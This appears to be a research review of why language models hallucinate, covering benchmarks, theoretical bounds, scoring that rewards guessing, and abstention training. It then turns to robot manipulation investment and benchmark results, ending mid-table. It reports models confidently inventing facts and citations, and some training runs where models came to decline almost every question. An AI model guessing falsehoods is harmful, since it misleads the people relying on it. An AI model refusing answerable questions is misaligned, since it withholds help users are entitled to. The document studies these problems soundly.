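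Models were better at recognising invented concepts when the question raised the possibility that they weren't real. Jung and Gonen found that six widely used open models wrongly accepted 16.2% of invented concepts when asked whether they existed, but supplied a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. Newer models were not always better. When asked about the meaning of invented names of events, works and places, Gemini 3.5 Flash failed to decline 18.9% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash 30.8%.

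Jung and Gonen called a real concept rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the collection, and common if it appeared at least 500 times. They compared abstention rates, meaning how often a model declined to answer, across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of concepts. The abstention rate for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare concepts, but only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variation, about 60% for rare concepts and 10% for common ones.

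A model that readily describes things that don't exist is therefore likely to answer readily about things it has barely encountered. However, seven of the eight models were small open models, and the 64 combinations are not independent because each model appears in eight of them. Some models that declined to describe most of the invented concepts also declined to describe many common ones, which reflects caution more than an awareness of what they know.

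Two tests can also correlate strongly while showing very different rates of false answers. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked several models about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined much more often when the item was invented. The researchers suggest that a rare item leaves enough of a trace in training data to make a model more likely to guess. Tests with invented items may therefore understate how often models give false answers about obscure real ones.

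When a model declines to answer, the rest of its reply can still be false. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies in which a model had declined, and found false information about related subjects in 11. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", one model cast doubt on the event but then described another fictitious accident, involving an airport shuttle train.

### The effect of web search

Search almost removes the problem for short questions whose answers are on the web. GPT-5-thinking got 95.1% of SimpleQA right with search, according to Fan and colleagues, compared with 55% without it. Since about 3% of the test is faulty, little room for improvement remains. Haas and colleagues likewise found nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified once models could use tools.

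Search also narrowed the gap between models. OpenAI reported that in its biography test, search cut false claims from 37.7% to 5.1% for o4-mini and from 3.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5-thinking. A small model that recalls little can evidently do well if it looks things up.

Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second model generates two follow-up questions, and outside programming the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. A grading system then retrieves the source, in full text where possible, and checks whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. Failing either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, the system checks for invented software packages and functions instead.

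With search, the average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal questions with search, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

On research questions, the two checks show what search repaired.

| Model | Search | Source wrong or missing | Source doesn't support the claim |
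|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the invented references. Most of the remaining errors were real sources cited for claims they do not support. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss these errors.

A true statement with the wrong citation still counts as a hallucination, and the grader's judgements about whether a source supported a claim differed from people's about 12% of the time. The rates are therefore not comparable with SimpleQA's. Both models date from late 2025.

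Some of the remaining errors occurred because the models could not open PDF files from their search results. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models cited work whose details they had not read. Fan and colleagues expect better retrieval and more computation to reduce such errors, but they think niche facts will remain harder because new ones keep appearing.

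## Why rare facts lead to false answers

A model could decline to answer whenever it lacks a fact, so gaps in its memory don't fully explain its false answers. An explanation also has to cover why pretrained models make up facts and why later training has only partly fixed this.

### Facts that follow no rule

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) distinguished arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Systematic facts follow rules that a model can learn and apply to new cases, such as the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523. Arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday or a stranger's date of birth, follow no such rule, so a model can't work them out if they are missing from its training text.

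A pretrained model will give an answer even when it never learned the fact, because pretraining rewards good prediction. Suppose a sentence begins with a stranger's name and "was born on", and the training text never gave the date. If all 365 dates are equally likely, the best prediction gives each the same probability. But when the model completes the sentence, it has to pick one date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

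A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to make language models calibrated, because if a model gives some group of texts too much probability overall, scaling that probability down lowers the loss, and the training algorithm makes adjustments of that kind. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining, but less so after the later training that reduced its false answers.

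### Judging statements and writing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalized the argument. It proved that a calibrated model must write false statements if it is bad at judging whether statements are valid.

Any language model can act as a judge, because it gives every statement a probability. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|. To test the judge, take a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the source of the training text and half are false ones picked at random. If the judge is wrong about a share m of the mixture, then the share h of false statements in the model's own writing satisfies

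h ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ (delta) measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

Each of the judge's two kinds of mistake implies that the model generates false statements. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the statement's weight in the test. If the judge rejects valid statements, calibration requires the model's total probability on all rejected statements to be about the same as their total probability in real text. The few valid statements among them can't account for much of that probability, so most of it falls on false ones.

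For the stranger's birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. This makes m = 1/2, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date is wrong. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model judges nearly every case correctly. Its m is close to zero, and the formula doesn't imply any errors.

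### Facts seen exactly once

The remaining step is to estimate how often a model will encounter a fact missing from its training text. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share from the facts that are present.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training collection concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Removing a random statement then has a 20% chance of leaving the collection without that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is much like the removed one, so about 20% of new statements should concern birthdays that the collection lacks. A calibrated pretrained model can only guess at those, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong, so it should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The model may still remember the birthdays it saw once, because their number is used only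 to estimate how many it never saw.

The exact result has some corrections. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

h ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that contain a fact seen exactly once, N is the number of examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. With s = 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, because the estimate is less certain. Kalai and colleagues also described a calibrated learning method whose error rate would be barely above 20% with 100 million examples, so no proof could raise the minimum much further.

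The 20% is an illustration, not a count of birthdays in a real collection. The proof also assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact has one wording, that one person's answer reveals nothing about another's, and that later questions cover the same mix of subjects as the training text. Real text has errors and varied wording, so Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse than the bound. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of their paper, that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between false answers, facts seen once and calibration.

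### Whether false answers are inevitable

The bound applies to calibrated models, and developers don't have to keep a model calibrated after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood. It would predict ordinary text very badly, so its δ would be large and the bound would not imply any errors.

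Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is inevitable. In their main proof, they list every possible model and every possible question, then define the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on, which leaves every model with at least one wrong answer. But they count any output that differs from the defined truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know." The proof shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but it doesn't rule out a model that never states a falsehood.

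### How models store facts

The statistical bound covers only facts that the model never saw. Models also forget or fail to store facts that were in their training text. Most paper titles should appear there repeatedly, because authors and publishers list them in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one reason, since a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, have to hold a great deal besides titles.

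In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies to measure how much they could store. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about one bit when it appeared 100 times. A birthday contains about 8.5 bits, since 2^8.5 is roughly 365. At two bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 1.6 billion birthdays, ignoring the space needed for names. Models therefore seem to have ample capacity for facts that appear often enough. The problem is too little repetition, and a fact that appears only once or twice is far outside the range they tested.

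Models trained on real text show a similar pattern. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Larger models did better, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions well when few training documents contained the relevant information.

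Larger models probably recall more facts for more than one reason. They have more room to store them, and Kushal Tirumala and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models also memorise text after fewer exposures and forget less of it as training continues. This fits the steady rise in recall in recent models and suggests that recall of the rarest facts will improve last.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

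A model that lacks a fact could still decline to answer if it detected the gap. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced features, which are activation patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and turned some up or down to test their role.

Researchers found that a language model's features for declining to answer are active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, features for known people suppress this default. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known name during the Batkin question, the model answered that he played chess.

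This mechanism can fail when a name is common in a model's training data but the model can recall little about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model couldn't recall a correct title. Fan and colleagues found that models decline more often when an artwork or paper is invented than when it is real but obscure, which the same mechanism may explain. The evidence for the mechanism comes from a few examples in one model, and the researchers reported that their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

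Models can also give a false answer even when they have the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a detail that ruled one out. The researchers also asked about that detail separately for each scientist.

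With little time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it had correctly answered separate questions about both facts. That share ranged from 36% to 80% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest shares, but it answered both separate questions correctly in about 97% of all cases, so most of its few errors were bound to fall in that group. Some correct answers to the separate questions could also have been lucky guesses. Claude's error rate was still lower when it had answered both correctly (19%) than when it had not (40%).

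Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to learned associations that override the deciding detail. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. The researchers suggest that more specific associations, such as between a person and an award, are responsible, but they couldn't check this because they didn't have access to the training text. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate to 6.2% and left Gemini's slightly higher. The test shows that missing knowledge isn't the only cause of false answers. Because it always required a choice between two names, it doesn't measure how often models would have declined to answer.

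### Scoring that rewards guesses

Developers can train a model to decline to answer, but most tests give them a reason not to. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might be right but a blank scores zero. Even guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2026, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth gave some, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could score lower than an answer containing false statements.

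A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and declining earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. (The 2025 paper printed a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) Artificial Analysis' index, which subtracts one point per error, corresponds to t = 0.5.

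Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A model could then guess freely in a quiz and decline to answer when the penalty is high, and developers would not have to agree on one penalty for every use.

They also tested whether scoring affects which remedies look worthwhile. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table gives the results when the question doesn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.

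| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check reduced correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points and wrong answers by 10 to 32 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the check's task was to pick the better of the two answers.

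The check can't catch an error that a model repeats confidently. Hu and colleagues tried several methods that look for signs of uncertainty in the answers Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave to the questions about pairs of scientists. These methods scored between 0.53 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. A method that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.99.

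Stating the penalty helped models less than one might expect from the incentive argument. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once the question included the rule. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Training on right-or-wrong tests may have made guessing hard to unlearn, which would fit the grading account. But the models may also be poor at estimating their own chance of being right, and changing the scoring wouldn't fix that by itself.

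GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, could clearly adjust how often it declined to answer. In Kalai and colleagues' run, it declined 63.2% of the questions by default and only 1.5% when told that errors carried no penalty. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

The model's default caution is evidence against a strong version of the grading account. While right-or-wrong benchmarks remained common, OpenAI released a model that declined most questions, and Google later sharply reduced false answers in its Gemini 4 models. Such benchmarks evidently don't prevent a determined developer from reducing guesses. The experiment shows that accuracy scores make one remedy look bad, but it doesn't measure how much those scores influenced any company's decisions.

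### Training models to decline

Developers can put a similar penalty into reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. Suppose a model tries a question twice, declining once and answering wrongly once. If training rewards only right answers, both attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the difference. Under TruthRL, the rewards are 0 and −1, so the advantage formula gives +1 for declining and −1 for the wrong answer.

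Wei and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieval. In retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Right, no retrieval | Wrong, no retrieval | Right, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
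| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

TruthRL training lowered the model's share of correct answers by about one point without retrieval and raised it by almost seven points with retrieval. But a developer could instead put the same effort into accuracy alone, and compared with that approach, TruthRL scored 5.7 points lower without retrieval and 7.8 points lower with it. For another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was about ten points in both cases. These losses are modest given that TruthRL removed well over half of the wrong answers, but they would lower a model's rank on an accuracy leaderboard.

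The loss of correct answers can be much larger on unfamiliar subjects. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on general search questions and then tested them on biomedical ones. Training with TruthRL's reward lowered the share of correct biomedical answers by 16.8 points for Llama and 18.0 for Qwen, compared with before training.

Gao and colleagues traced the problem to the start of training, when many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and refusals. Declining gets the higher reward in these groups, so the model learns to decline before it learns to answer better. In one run, the model soon declined every question, which made all the rewards equal, and training stopped having any effect.

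Their remedy, KARL, makes the reward depend on the group of attempts at a question. If at least one attempt is right, the program rewards right answers and penalises both errors and refusals. If none is right, it rewards refusals. To keep the model from giving up early, they first trained it on a mixture in which, for half the questions, only right answers earned a reward. The table gives the results for Llama.

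| Training | Right, general questions | Wrong, general questions | Right, biomedical | Wrong, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

KARL kept many more correct answers than TruthRL's reward did, but also produced a few more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues report that KARL reduces hallucinations while maintaining accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with training for accuracy alone, KARL's accuracy was 13.6 points lower on general questions and 8.3 points lower on biomedical ones.

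KARL's reward also counts a question as known if the model gets it right once in a group of attempts, even by luck. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt will get at least one of eight right 57% of the time, and the reward then penalises it for declining a question it usually gets wrong.

The size of the reward for declining to answer is hard to set. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Granite went from almost never declining medical multiple-choice questions to always declining them as that reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3. At 0.3, the somewhat larger Qwen-3-4B declined 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models so rarely said "I don't know" that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

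Adding unanswerable questions to the training data is a less precise method. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained models that search for information, making 20% of the questions unanswerable raised refusals from 0.5% to 29.3% and lowered correct answers from 47.2% to 42.5%. Training the model to imitate examples, 20% of which were refusals, had smaller effects. The model declined 13.1% of the time, and correct answers fell by 1.8 percentage points.

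Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and fairly ordinary questions. They are good evidence that training can change which questions a model declines to answer, but weaker evidence of how many correct answers a leading model would lose.

### What retrieval adds

Retrieval addresses missing facts more directly, because the model can read a fact instead of recalling it. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting had no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. These results are close to a best case, because the profiles always contained the deciding fact and nobody had to search for them.

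Results are weaker when a program has to find the documents. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, retrieval raised the untrained Llama model's correct answers by 5.6 points and its wrong answers by one point. The model declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 15%, and apparently answered some questions that the documents didn't help with. On questions that require linking several facts, correct answers rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%, while wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. Qwen benefited more. On average, its correct answers rose by 15.9 points and its wrong answers fell by 14.9 points.

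Retrieval therefore need not reduce the number of correct answers, but it can make a model answer too often. Wei and colleagues warn that irrelevant or wrong documents can mislead the model. Mohsin and colleagues add that prompt space is limited, so a poor ranking can leave out the relevant passage, and that a model may make little use of the passage even when it is included.

Training models to decline corrects some of this. With both retrieval and TruthRL, Llama's share of correct answers was 12.3 points higher than with neither, and its share of wrong answers was 34.3 points lower. Some facts, such as a birthday that someone has never made public, will not be in any document a search can find. For these, a model still has to recognise that the search has failed, and right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing.

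## Robot handling of objects: investment and measured reliability

Dexterous manipulation means handling objects through careful contact, with the robot adjusting its grip, force or position as it works. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. Picking and placing means grasping an object, carrying it somewhere and letting go. Contact-rich assembly means fitting things together, such as a plug into a socket or a key into a lock, where a small misalignment can jam them. In-hand manipulation means moving an object within the hand, as people do when they turn a pen round to write. Some tasks don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Folding a towel requires no assembly, but the cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

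Companies and universities have worked on robot handling of objects for more than a decade. Robots now pick and place objects reliably in some warehouses, but most robotic assembly remains in the laboratory.

### From picking contests to humanoid robots

The first Amazon Picking Challenge, in 2015, tested picking and placing. Each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve items from a warehouse shelf, all drawn from a preselected set of 25 products. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, report that the 26 teams picked a total of 36 correct items out of a possible 312. About half of the teams scored zero. The winners, from the Technische Universität Berlin, picked ten of their twelve items and one wrong item. Small variations caused trouble. One product, a rubber duck, sometimes came in a plastic bag, which made it much harder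 for the robots to recognise.

*Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the average picking score of the ten best teams was 38% higher than in 2015, even though the shelves were more cluttered. The winning robot picked nine of its twelve items.

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google project that ran between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time for two months and recorded over 800,000 grasp attempts. The researchers used the recordings to train a neural network that predicts, from camera images, whether a movement will end in a successful grasp. The robot used these predictions to correct its movements as it reached, and it could grasp objects that were not in the training data.

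In 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube, a demonstration of in-hand manipulation. By July 2021, it had closed its robotics team. Cofounder Wojciech Zaremba blamed a shortage of data, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. He still believed in the team's approach but thought that some components were missing, according to Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*. OpenAI later returned to robotics, as The Robot Report covered. The closure is evidence that the problem was hard, since OpenAI had the money to continue, but it also stopped one of the best-known efforts on in-hand manipulation for several years.

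Venture capital firms had put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot companies in 2026 by the end of November, more than double the record set in all of 2025, according to figures from the data company Dealroom reported in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This total is a rough measure of spending on dexterity because it includes money for legs, batteries and factories, and leaves out companies that build only robot arms or the software for them.

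Experts disagree about how soon the money will pay off. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* contrasts two forecasts from 2025. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, thought the problem was a few years from a solution. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

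### Eleven tasks in February 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, assessed what robots could do without human control. They looked at eleven handling tasks and three navigation tasks, and placed each at one of five stages:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
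- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, in a few places or under narrow conditions.
- **Production deployment:** companies use the robots commercially, and the economic value is proven.

The table gives their verdicts on the handling tasks.

| Task | Stage | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
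| Picking and placing varied warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99% success, according to roboticists |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% in a one-hour demonstration, at a quarter of human speed |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 99% of towels acceptable to commercial clients |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | All parts of the task shown, some in new homes, but often not at the first try |
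| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Keys, earphones and shoelaces, usually at a third to a fifth of human speed |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Success only with sockets that are easy to reach |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Parts of the job, never all of it |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has closed the bag |
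| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | The whole task, with spills |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Single skills such as grilling meat, but no complete pasta dish or salad |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews rather than published measurements, but paying customers are reasonable evidence that the robots work. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles goods as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. So the gap that the 2015 contest exposed closed for this kind of work, but it took about ten years, compared with roughly two for olympiad mathematics or computer use.

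Towel folding is the best-documented success outside warehouses. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. At that volume, the remaining 1% is about 2,000 towels. The robots handled only simple, uniform items. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general robot policies, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder clothes such as jeans. (A robot policy is the program or trained model that turns what a robot senses into movements.)

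Physical Intelligence also attempted a harder set of household tasks, which the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed in 2025 as a "Humanoid Olympics" after watching robots compete at football and boxing. The tasks included turning a key in a lock and folding an inside-out T-shirt. The company trained its latest model further on these tasks and published the results that December. Its success rate averaged about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain. That is far too low for a household product, but much better than Holson had expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers but no sense of touch.

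The key-turning demonstration also shows why one success can mislead. The robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that the company had trained it on those particular locks. They found no demonstration with other locks. They use "transfer" to mean success on objects, places or tasks outside the training data, and consider its absence the main obstacle to wider use. Developers had not shown transfer for most tasks, with the exceptions of laundry and tidying. One of Physical Intelligence's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and another tidied homes that were not in its training data.

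A factory often doesn't need transfer, because its owner can arrange the work around the robot. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors hang on flexible cables, so this is contact-rich assembly. If the claim is accurate and the robots pay for themselves, Brooks' forecast was too pessimistic about factories, though a battery line is far more predictable than a home.

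### Controlled tests of robot policies

Much of the evidence in Epoch AI's review came from companies' own demonstrations. Controlled tests are slower and more expensive because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu et al., 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the most careful tests of whether a policy learns a task better if it has first trained on many others. The researchers trained models on about 1,700 hours of recorded robot movements, trained them further on each test task, and compared them with separate policies trained on the test task alone. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation.

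In the real trials, the person supervising the robot did not know which policy was controlling it, and the policies alternated in random order. Before each attempt, the supervisor lined up the objects with a reference picture laid over the live camera view. A second group checked about a quarter of the recorded trials and disagreed about success in only 2.3% of them.

The models with broad training did better overall on familiar and new tasks. In one new task, setting a breakfast table, the policy with no broad training never succeeded even with all the demonstrations, while a broadly trained model did better with only 15% of them. Across the more demanding tests, broad training cut the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five.

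These results are good evidence about a training method, but they don't measure how close robots are to being useful, because the institute made the tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time. The study was rigorous but not independent, since the institute tested its own models.

Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. If a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 64%. A laboratory that gets 50% with an old method and 60% with a new one, in 50 trials each, has therefore not shown an improvement.

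The people running a test can also distort its results. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *RoboChallenge* that the measured success rate could range from 0% to 100% for the same policy, task and objects. When a policy's developers ran the trials, they learned where the robot was most likely to succeed and put the objects there. Yakefu and colleagues therefore used reference pictures to position the objects, as the Toyota team had.

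The test has 30 tasks on or around a table, and developers get up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task for training. The best policy in October 2025 was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Developers build such a model by training a model of images and text on recorded robot movements. π0.5 completed 42.67% of its attempts, compared with 28.33% for its predecessor, π0. A version of π0.5 that volunteers had trained as a generalist completed 17.67%.

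Other groups compare policies in pairs, which reduces the effect of differences between laboratories. In *RoboArena* (2025), testers at seven academic institutions ran two policies one after the other on the same task, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. They made over 600 such comparisons. The method depends on testers completing the comparisons they are assigned, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some participating teams often did not.

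The largest test of this kind, described in *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), took place in September and October 2026. Paid operators ran 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. They made up tasks from whatever objects were at hand, and no policy was trained for those tasks. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task. The systems included three general-purpose AI models, which did about as well as the specialised robot policies. Success rates fell with difficulty, from 30.7% on the tasks that operators rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest.

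Nguyen and colleagues also chose five fixed tasks for each of four robots and trained five policies on 100 demonstrations per task. The results were completely different:

| Robot | Average success of the best policy |
|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | 82.4% |
| Franka, a research arm | 84.0% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | 93.6% |
| Unitree G1, a walking humanoid | 0% |

The team recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so these scores reflect very little transfer to new places or hardware. The gap between them and the 13% supports Epoch AI's conclusion, although the tasks in the two parts of the study also differed in difficulty. The humanoid scored zero despite the large investment in humanoids, but its tasks combined walking with handling, and the G1 is a cheap model with simple grippers.

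π0.5 was the best policy on both the Franka and YAM robots. Anyone who set its 42.67% in RoboChallenge beside its 93.6% a year later would see very fast progress, but both scores belong to the same base model, and the later one came after training on fewer demonstrations. The tasks and robots account for much of the difference. Scores from separate robot tests therefore can't show whether the field is moving slowly or quickly.

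Simulation makes tests easier to repeat. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) built eight tasks in simulated rooms, most with 1,000 different starting arrangements. They kept only arrangements that a planning program with full knowledge of the scene could solve. In October 2026 they tested five policies without further training, and none scored above 30% on any task.

| Task | Best success rate |
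|---|---|
| Pick up an object by the appropriate part, such as a pan's handle | 26.6% |
| Pick an object out of surrounding clutter | 18.0% |
| Pack objects that other objects cover | 14.2% |
| Find a ball under one of two mugs | 0.3% |
| Stack blocks in order of size | 0.2% |
| Take an object out of a closed container | 0% |

Many of the failures had causes other than poor grip. In crowded scenes, the robots often went for the wrong object. Success rates nearly doubled when Guru and colleagues counted any grasp as a success, instead of only a grasp on the right part. The ball task requires the robot to remember what it saw earlier, and the tested policies had no such memory. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how well robots handle objects in untidy rooms than of their dexterity alone.

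Guru and colleagues checked their simulation against real robots on one task, picking from clutter. The five policies ranked in the same order in both, and the simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.79. This supports the ranking well, but the exact percentages less strongly. Several team members work at the Allen Institute for AI, which built one of the five policies, MolmoAct2, but it did not come first overall, so there is little sign of favouritism.

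All the robots in RoboColosseum and MolmoSpaces-CommonSense had simple grippers that open and close. Such a gripper can turn an object by pushing it against a table, but can't roll the object between fingers as a hand does. In-hand manipulation, which OpenAI worked on until it closed its robotics team, is almost absent from these large comparisons.

### Generalist's 99%

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced a model with a much higher score than these modest ones. It averaged 99% success on several tasks after about one hour of robot data for each. Generalist's *GEN-1* compares the new model with GEN-0, the company's model from five months earlier, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no broad training.

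| Task | No broad training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
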